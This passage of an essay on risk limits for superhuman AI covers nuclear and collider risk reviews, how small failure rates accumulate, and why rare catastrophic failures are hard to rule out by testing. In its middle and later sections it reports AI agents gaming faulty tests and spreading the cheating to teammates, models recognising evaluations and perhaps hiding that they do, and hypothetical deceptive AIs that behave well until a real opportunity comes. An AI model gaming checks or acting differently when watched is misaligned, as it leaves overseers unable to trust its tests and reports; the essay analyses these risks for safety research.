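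The famous figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth were more than about three in one million, and that the chance had been calculated to be slightly lower.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone calculated such a figure. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no probability in the 1946 report and no result from which to derive one. In the 1970s Bethe wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, adds that Bethe thought Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 Bethe told Kent through an intermediary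 that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large. But Kent notes that Compton seems never to have corrected the article, and infers that Compton probably did give the figure.

Bethe was right that the atmosphere either can catch fire or can't. But the people who approved the test could still have had a nonzero credence that the physicists had made a mistake. Compton's number makes more sense as that kind of credence than as the result of a calculation.

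One can also reject the number as an estimate but take it seriously as a limit. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all has an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, fewer than the war killed on an average day. The project's scientists also feared that Germany might build a bomb first. Compton may have thought three in a million was the most he could accept even under those conditions. The engineer writing for MIRI compares this with a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Even 5 percent is about 17,000 times three in a million.

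Trinity is a weak precedent for accepting a chance of extinction. If Bethe's account is right, the leading physicists went ahead because they were sure there was no such danger. Fermi jokingly took bets on it just before the test, but Bethe said that Fermi didn't believe in the danger and wanted to relieve the tension. If Buck's account is right, one senior official accepted a risk of slightly less than three in a million during a world war, and the public had no say.

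### The collider reviews

A similar question came up in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek had mentioned in a magazine that such collisions might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of an unusual kind of matter. In the worst case, a strangelet would absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this disaster "not plausible", but reporters took an interest. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on the danger.

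Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions that would all have to hold for strange matter to cause a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, RHIC's collisions would have to produce such lumps, and the lumps would have to be negatively charged. Experts considered each condition unlikely.

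The reviewers also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. About 10^28 of the collisions between iron nuclei there had at least as much energy as those in an earlier Brookhaven machine, and none had turned the Moon into strange matter. Another fear was that a collision might knock empty space into a lower-energy state, destroying everything. Comparable collisions had happened about 10^47 times within the part of the universe that could have affected us, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11. Dividing RHIC's total by the natural one gives an upper bound of about 2 in 10^36 on the chance that RHIC would cause this disaster.

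The Moon argument has a gap, because a strangelet made on the Moon by a cosmic ray would fly off at great speed and probably break apart, whereas one made in a collider might be nearly at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions would produce slow strangelets, which would end up in newly forming stars and could make them explode. From the observed number of exploding stars, they calculated that the chance of a dangerous strangelet was below one in 10^19 per collision. Over RHIC's planned ten years, that bounds the risk at 2 in 100 million, and they concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

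Kent found this reasoning badly wrong. Dar and colleagues had shown only that disaster was unlikely to come early in a 500-million-year run of collisions. At exactly their bound, such a run would produce one dangerous strangelet on average, which means about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

Kent's main objection concerned the ten-year figure. A chance of 2 in 100 million, multiplied by the six billion people then alive, gives 120 expected deaths. Kent thought the government would never have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He argued that, by the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people. The leader of CERN's panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but this is an ordinary expected-loss calculation.

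Kent then asked what limit would match existing policy. British radiation rules for nuclear waste capped the yearly risk of an event that would typically kill about five people at one in a million. Scaling this up to the death of everyone alive gives a limit of about one in 10^15 per year. When Kent also counted future generations, using rough assumptions, the limit fell to one in 10^22.

The figure of 2 in 100 million was an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. Kent accepted that the risk was exactly zero if current theory was correct, but objected that the bound alone did not provide enough reassurance. The Brookhaven reviewers relied mainly on theory, but in their first version they also described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticized this, they removed the phrase and wrote that they would not try to decide what risk was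 acceptable.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN, raised similar fears about tiny black holes. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic-ray collisions had already matched about 100,000 LHC research programs on Earth and 10^31 across the visible universe. For black holes that might pass straight through the Earth, they pointed to very dense stars, which would have stopped such black holes and yet have survived. They found "no basis for any conceivable threat". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that the physicists had changed their safety argument as theories changed, but does not claim that this made the LHC dangerous.

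In both reviews, unlike in the nuclear system, the laboratories chose the reviewers. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN. Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable limit on the risk before any such experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

The case of particle colliders provides little support for the inference from institutions. Reviewers of collider safety argued that the disaster would not happen, not that some chance of it was acceptable. They could also cite billions of years of the same kind of collision occurring in nature without harm, and there is no comparable record for superhuman AI.

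Kent's objection doesn't support a zero limit either. He asks how many certain deaths people would accept for the same benefit, and that number is not always zero. At Russell's proposed limit of one in 100 million per year, a superhuman AI would cause 80 expected deaths a year among eight billion people, far fewer than cars cause, and society permits cars. Kent admitted that a fair comparison must include benefits, and thought most people would accept perhaps ten deaths or fewer for RHIC.

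He was more critical of the usual reason for choosing a limit like Russell's, which is that it matches the risk from asteroids. A company isn't entitled to kill 10,000 people a year on the grounds that everyone dies of something and nobody would notice the difference. Likewise, an unavoidable natural risk does not by itself justify adding an avoidable one.

### Toleration and endorsement

Nuclear arsenals are a better example of institutions knowingly tolerating a risk of catastrophe. Hellman put the chance of deterrence failing at about 1 percent a year, and governments have kept their weapons through several serious false alarms. If they are right to keep them, perhaps a similar risk from AI would be acceptable.

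But people can tolerate a risk without judging that someone was right to create it. No government can abolish nuclear weapons alone. If one country gave up its own, other countries' weapons would still endanger its people, and the danger might grow if rivals no longer feared retaliation. A citizen of that country can therefore oppose unilateral disarmament and still wish that nobody had ever built the bomb. Hellman lives with the yearly risk like everyone else, but he considers it far too high.

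Governments also treat existing arsenals differently from new ones. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, but the treaty let five keep theirs for the time being. If tolerating the existing weapons meant that their level of risk was acceptable in general, governments would have little reason to stop other countries from adding a similar risk.

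Some people endorse nuclear weapons because they think the fear of retaliation has prevented another world war. This argument from benefits needs evidence that the weapons have saved more lives than they put at risk. Anyone who makes the same argument for AI needs similar evidence about AI, and can't rely on the fact that nuclear weapons exist.

A company deciding whether to build the first superhuman AI is more like a country deciding whether to build a new arsenal, because it can still choose not to add the risk. The company may reply that a competitor will build one anyway, but that is also a reason to seek an agreement that stops all competitors at once.

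### What a refusal of all such risks would forbid

Defenders of a nonzero limit can reply that a ban on every conceivable chance of extinction would have stopped things people are now glad to have, including RHIC and the LHC. In 1999 nobody could prove with complete certainty that RHIC was safe, because the proof depended on physical theories that might contain a mistake. The same was true of the LHC, where physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012.

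This is a strong reply to a limit of zero but a much weaker one to a very low limit, because good theory and billions of years of cosmic rays might have brought people's credence in disaster below that limit. It also relies partly on hindsight. We can't infer from the colliders' good results how large a risk the physicists were entitled to take beforehand, just as surviving Russian roulette doesn't show that it was sensible to play.

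Kent considered the objection that strict limits would make progress impossible. He answered that physicists could probably have greatly reduced the bounds on RHIC's risk through more theoretical work and a cautious series of smaller experiments. He accepted that strict limits would delay some experiments and might prevent others. If nobody could apply such limits consistently, he thought people should reconsider them, but he wanted to see specific examples first.

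Delaying the collider by a few years would have done physics fairly little harm. Delaying an AI that could cure common diseases might lead to many deaths, so his answer is harder to accept for AI. But the physicists had strong evidence that the collider disaster could not happen, and AI developers have no similar evidence about superhuman AI.

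## How speed, copies and time turn a small rate into a large risk

Suppose AI developers had evidence as good as the collider physicists' that their system would cause a catastrophe in only one of every billion decisions. That would be an excellent record for a person. An official who made 100 decisions a day at that rate would need about 19,000 years to reach an even chance of causing a catastrophe. An AI that millions of people use might make ten million decisions a day, and it would reach an even chance in 69 days.

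### Adding up small chances

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe on one occasion. Over n independent occasions, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe every time is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is one in a billion and the AI makes ten million decisions a day, n is 3.65 billion for a year, and the formula gives about a 97 percent chance of catastrophe within that year. When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of catastrophes, which here is 3.65. An AI that is ten times as reliable but makes ten times as many decisions is therefore just as dangerous.

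To hold the yearly risk to one in 10,000, the AI would need a rate of about 2.7 in 100 trillion per decision, which is 36,500 times lower than one in a billion. Meeting Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year would require a rate 10,000 times lower still.

Real decisions don't all carry the same risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give a version of the formula that allows for this. They multiply the chances that each query passes without a bad output, then subtract the product from one to get the chance of at least one bad output. They point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public sends it billions a day. They also note that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to go wrong.

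Suppose that each day 9,999,999 of the AI's ten million decisions are perfectly safe and the other one has a 1 in 100 chance of ending in catastrophe. The average risk is still one in a billion per decision, and the yearly risk is still about 97 percent. But people could remove all of that risk by taking one decision a day away from the AI, if they knew which one.

### Counting only the dangerous decisions

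Most of an AI's decisions, such as which date format to use in a spreadsheet, couldn't cause a catastrophe however badly they went. So n should count only the AI's exposure, meaning the occasions on which it could take a catastrophic action.

Suppose an AI makes ten million decisions a day, and one in a million is dangerous. It then faces ten dangerous decisions a day, or 3,650 a year. If its chance of causing a catastrophe is one in a billion for each, the yearly risk is about one in 270,000. The AI could fail once in every 37 million dangerous decisions and still meet a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years.

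This objection is correct, but it helps only if one in a billion is the chance of failure on each dangerous occasion. If that figure is an average over all the AI's decisions, the failures all came from the dangerous ones, so the failure rate on those must be one in a thousand. At that rate, 3,650 dangerous decisions a year bring the risk back to 97 percent. Anyone who quotes a rate has to count the failures and the occasions over the same set of decisions.

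A bad decision may also fall short of a catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a typical path to extinction as a series of steps in which the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and the survivors fail to recover. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, partly because people live in many different places and some could adapt even after a global disaster. If only one bad decision in 1,000 led to all of these steps, the catastrophe rate would be 1,000 times lower than the rate of bad decisions.

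That discount is fairly safe for random faults but less safe for a superhuman AI with harmful aims, which could wait until the barriers were weak. Its exposure would also be hard to estimate.

### Copies that share a defect

The formula also assumes that the occasions are independent, but copies of one AI share any defect it got from training. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that training has given a model a dangerous defect. If the developer runs 1,000 copies, there is a 1 percent chance that all of them are dangerous and a 99 percent chance that none are. Running more copies barely raises the chance of failure, but it makes any failure much larger.

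If 1,000 officials who differ from one another each have an independent 1 percent chance of being dangerous, the average number of dangerous individuals is also ten. But at least one official is almost certain to be dangerous, and the chance that 50 or more are is far below one in a trillion.

Which group is safer depends on how much harm one member can do alone. If a single bad actor could cause a catastrophe, the officials would be much more dangerous, because they would almost certainly include at least one, compared with a 1 percent chance for the copies. If a catastrophe needed hundreds of bad actors, or if the trustworthy members could stop the rest, the copies would be more dangerous.

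Officials can also check each other's work, which helps if they make different mistakes. Copies with the same defect would probably make the same mistakes. People can share faults too, but they seldom have as much in common as two copies of a program.

Removing dangerous copies could also be harder than removing unreliable people. When the American military removed unreliable people from nuclear duty, the others stayed at work. A company that found a defect in its model would have to withdraw or repair every copy, perhaps while hospitals and power companies depended on them. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same models. But one successful repair would fix every copy, whereas the military has to retrain people one at a time.

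Safeguards can also share a weakness. Developers often plan to combine several imperfect ones, hoping that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) looks for conditions that could defeat many of them at once, such as an AI that learns early in training to fake good behavior, or AIs that collude. If there is a 5 percent chance that the AI is a deceiver skilled enough to get past every safeguard, the chance that they all fail is at least 5 percent, however many there are.

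### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Copies can also influence each other. Two studies from November 2026 looked at AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming task with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and report the problem if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

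Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Others worked in teams and had access to a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the record contained a cheating submission marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work. At those rates, three agents acting independently on the same record would all cheat about 83 percent of the time after an accepted cheat, and about once in 15,600 times after honest work.

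Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors and one agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. After three more rounds, cheating reached 30 percent where honest agents stayed silent but stayed at 12 percent where they posted warnings.

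The effect had limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any experiment, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat by a teammate.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

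The teams' programs generally caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share caught was about 59 percentage points lower. With two older models, the gap was 5 points or less. But the gap wasn't always wider for more capable models. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

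On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it once they noticed. These three differences accounted for about 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents. Each programming agent tended to stick to its own part, and no agent took charge of the whole. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

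The agents in these studies wrote code to pass a bad test, or a poor medical program that no hospital used. Neither act was catastrophic, so neither study measures a catastrophe rate. But both are evidence against estimating a group's risk by testing one agent and multiplying by the number of agents. In Vaid's experiments, the same model with the same instructions cheated rarely or nearly always, depending on what its teammates had done.

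### Whether the risk falls over time

A risk that looks negligible in one year can be large over many. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 percent in a century and 63 percent in 1,000 years. If the risk instead starts at 0.1 percent and falls by 5 percent of its value each year, the cumulative chance never exceeds 2 percent.

Humanity has a good chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risks of catastrophe add up to a small number, and risks that keep falling can still add up to a large one. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent in the first year and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so that it is half as large in the fourth year and a tenth as large in the hundredth. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 6 percent over the first 1,000 years but 86 percent over the first million.

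A small constant rate can take a very long time to add up to a large risk, although a defender of the zero limit could point out that any constant rate above zero eventually makes a catastrophe certain. At Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year, the total risk over 1,000 years is one in 100,000, and it takes about a million years to reach 1 percent. People would also have that time to reduce the rate further.

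In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of existential catastrophe is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Many people who warn about extinction rely on this hypothesis, often without arguing for it in detail. Thorstad doubts that the risk from all causes will fall as fast as many people hope.

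Thorstad starts with a simple model in which the risk per century is constant and every century of human life has the same value. If the risk is r, the expected future is worth (1 − r)/r centuries, which is four centuries at a risk of 20 percent and 999 at 0.1 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is high and will stay high should therefore expect humanity to have a short future, and preventing one catastrophe is worth less if another will probably follow soon.

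The future is worth much more if the danger passes, but Thorstad shows that this holds only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterward. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is then worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably not survive that period.

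Thorstad doubts that both conditions hold. People usually think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. Some hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how that would happen or why it would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As societies get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this spending can push the risk toward zero quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* noted that the result depends on safety research cutting the risk exponentially and quickly.

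Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst risks probably come from technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it. And countries may spend too little on safety because each would rather let the others pay.

The case for falling risk often depends on AI. EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He gives some reasons that have little to do with AI, including cheap ways to detect new diseases and space settlements that could survive a disaster on Earth. But he also expects aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI, and AI police to enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Thorstad leaves this kind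 of argument aside because it raises too many separate questions about AI.

If Shulman is right, a superhuman AI could permanently lower the yearly risk. But people would first have to build a safe one, so his forecast is of little use for estimating the risk of building it.

### A climb to Armageddon

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) argues that if failure is bound to come, safety measures might do harm by delaying it. In its analogy, a climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk four feet up to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would not save her but would let her climb high enough that the fall killed her instead of breaking a few bones.

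The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome people should expect.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle and invite readers to find the false premise, though they think the argument is hard to answer. They don't extend it to ordinary precautions, since sterilizing a scalpel doesn't make scalpels more dangerous later.

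The accumulation formula helps to show when the argument works. Suppose AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe for its first ten years, and that after that any failure is a catastrophe. Safety measures cut the chance of failure from 10 percent a year to 1 percent. The chance of catastrophe then depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and on whether an early, smaller failure would make people give up AI for good:

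| Dangerous period | Effect of an early failure | Chance of catastrophe at 10% a year | Chance of catastrophe at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | People give up AI | 31% | 16% |
| 20 years | People carry on | 88% | 18% |
| Forever | People give up AI | 35% | 90% |
| Forever | People carry on | 100% | 100% |

Safety measures raise the risk only in the third row, where the danger never ends and a small disaster would stop people from building more AI. If the danger ends after 20 years, safety measures help whether or not people would give up AI after a small disaster.

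Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists say safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Mitigators accept that AI will fail but would limit the damage. Holists say we should look beyond the first failure, because we may learn from it or AI may do enough good in the meantime.

The paper gives three reasons to doubt these replies. First, safety depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators, who can only become so reliable. Second, each further step toward perfect safety is harder than the one before, while doing damage takes no precision. Third, even if AI helps to improve safety as fast as it increases the danger, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a brief lapse in safety may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

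These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make a failure certain. Even without perfect safety, the total risk over time can stay small if the yearly risk falls fast enough, as in the example where it falls by 5 percent a year. Whether fallible people could keep reducing the risk that fast is an open question. The first premise is also easier to accept for an accident that kills 10,000 people than for one that kills everyone.

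One of the paper's examples shows why the first failure can be the wrong thing to measure. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. They should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they argue that AI is different because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen, and because a small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one. That is possible, but their case against safety measures then depends on people responding well to the early disaster, even though they answered the holists by saying that people may learn too slowly.

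On an online forum, one reader asked whether the paper by Cappelen and colleagues simply assumed its conclusion. Another said that the story of the chalk leaves out the main safety measure Yudkowsky and others want, a halt to AI development. A climber who is certain to fall if she keeps going can be told to come down while she is still four feet up. The paper's argument gives no reason against a halt, because a halt would keep AI from becoming more powerful before it failed. The three philosophers mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one policy that might follow from their argument.

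## Whether a very low rate could be shown before use

Russell would accept a superhuman AI whose chance of causing extinction was below one in 100 million a year. That limit is useful only if someone can tell whether an AI meets it, preferably before anyone relies on the AI. Engineers who build software for aircraft and reactors have worked on a milder version of this problem for decades, and have mostly concluded that testing alone can't solve it.

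### How many trials it would take

The obvious method is to run the system many times and see whether it fails. After n independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a system with that failure rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing every trial. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same rule, 37 years without an accidental nuclear war rule out, with the same confidence, only rates above about 8 percent a year.

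By this rule, showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a billion takes three billion. If the system fails once during the longer test, the total rises to about 4.7 billion. Checking by observation alone that an AI met Russell's limit would take 300 million years without a catastrophe.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, at NASA in 1993, considered flight-control software required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

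Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1 percent after they had removed six. But the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli projected that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight-control standard, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

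Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give just even odds that it will run for another 1,000. A developer's good record doesn't add much. If all n systems produced by a method have been safe, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next system is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. An AI company with ten safe releases might be in a worse position, because its next model would probably be more capable than any of the ten.

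Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that have to respond only rarely and whose inputs testers can run through quickly. They can test such a system to a very low failure rate. At a tenth of a second per test, a program that responds once a day would take a little over a year to test to the flight-control standard.

An AI's dangerous decisions may be rare in this way. The AI in an earlier example faced 3,650 of them a year. To show that its yearly risk was below one in 10,000, testers would need about 110 million clean trials of such decisions. If each took a minute to simulate, 1,000 machines could finish in 76 days. Russell's limit would require 10,000 times as many trials, which would take a million machines about two years. That would be expensive but not obviously impossible.

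The number of trials may therefore not be the main obstacle. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after 20 years and noted that cheap computers had made much longer tests affordable. Other doubts remained, such as whether the test setup and the method of judging the program's answers could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers could show, saying that it depends on the system and the evidence.

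### Testing an AI that may recognize the test

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use, but testers can't safely give a superhuman AI even one real chance to cause a catastrophe. They can test weaker AIs, which raises the difficulties described in the one-try argument, or they can test the superhuman AI in a simulation and hope it acts as it would in reality.

Current AI models can often tell tests from real use. In its 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. The model's internal activity also appeared to distinguish the two fairly well, although the effect on its behavior had so far been modest. OpenAI researchers wrote that such awareness had already affected the results of some alignment tests.

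In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model's responses had often included remarks that the scenarios were tests. The company said it did not trust the tests to represent the model's behavior in similar real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol remarked on being tested in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo warned that the drop might only mean the awareness had become harder to detect.

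Suppose developers think there is a 1 percent chance that their AI is a deceiver waiting for a real opportunity. If a deceiver would recognize every test, it would pass them all, just as a safe AI would, so even a billion clean tests would leave the developers' estimate at 1 percent. But if one test in 1,000 would fool it completely, a deceiver would have only about a one-in-22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 tests. A clean record would then lower the developers' estimate from 1 percent to about one in two million.

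A few tests that the AI mistakes for real use give better evidence than any number of tests it recognizes. But developers would have to know how often the AI makes that mistake, and a cautious deceptive AI would behave well whenever it thought it might be in a test.

Tests built from real use may be more convincing. According to the blog ngloverr, OpenAI replays 1.3 million past conversations to a new model before releasing it, and models rarely notice they are being tested. If none of the replies went wrong, the rule of three would put the failure rate for conversations of that kind below about one in 430,000. But a model that handles ordinary conversations well might still misuse a real chance to take power. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

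### Estimating rare behavior from smaller samples

Testers can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the system came to failing. Jones and colleagues do this for language models. Because a model picks its words partly at random, it may still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer to a request it nearly always refuses. The researchers measure that chance for every request in a test set, then use the ten highest values to project the highest value in a much larger set.

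For example, the riskiest of 100 requests might have a one-in-10^8 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 a one-in-10^6 chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the method assumes that it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in requests, to 4.5 for 10,000 and about 3.4 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then have about a one-in-2,400 chance, and the developer could act on this estimate before seeing any harmful answers.

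Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, their forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

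Forecasting a one-in-a-billion rate this way from 1,000 test requests would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, but the researchers checked forecasts only for sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the test set. They also assumed that real requests resemble the test requests, which may not hold if attackers adapt to the model's refusals. They tested for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, only with multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently on a real task. The method also needs some trace of the bad behavior to appear in the tests, and a deceptive model that recognized every test might leave none.

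Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose making statistical tests part of the law. A regulator would set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions that a system must handle. The developer would then have to show by sampling that the system stays below that rate in those conditions. One advantage is that the regulator would have to state the acceptable rate publicly before the test.

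Their example is a car's emergency brake, which has to recognize pedestrians despite glare or a scratched lens. The testing software makes random variations of each of many pictures and records how confident the system is in its most plausible wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the software can calculate how often one would be high enough to cause an error, even if no error occurred in the sample. It then averages the estimated error rates over all the pictures and adds a margin for sampling error.

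That margin is a problem at very low rates because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that takes no advantage of failures being rare. Shrinking it to one in a billion with 99 percent confidence would take about 2.3 × 10^18 pictures, roughly 500 million times as many as counting failures would. The method has also been tested so far at much higher failure rates. In one test on text with typing errors, it estimated that a language model would withstand 94.44 percent of them, and the true figure was 94.61 percent. That difference of 0.17 percentage points is small for this test, but it is 1.7 million times one in a billion.

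Levy and Perl acknowledge several other limits. Language models' scores often don't follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee doesn't hold when they don't. The certificate covers only random variations within the stated conditions, not new conditions or a hostile person looking for a weak spot. Random sampling could also miss a small group of inputs that leads to catastrophe. These limits matter more for a superhuman AI than for a brake, because nobody could list all the conditions the AI might meet, and the AI might look for weak spots itself.

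Older methods of risk assessment, such as fault trees, work for reactors because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that the same assumption fits general-purpose AI poorly. It also found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, although the EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods.

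Developers tend to describe the remaining risk in words rather than numbers. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. The reliability engineer writing for MIRI in December 2025 knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk left after its precautions.

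### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a developer overcomes these problems and publishes an argument that its AI has only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure holds only if the argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then:

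P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent if it does. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is mistaken adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, so the total is also about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the published figure, and lowering the published figure further would hardly change the total.

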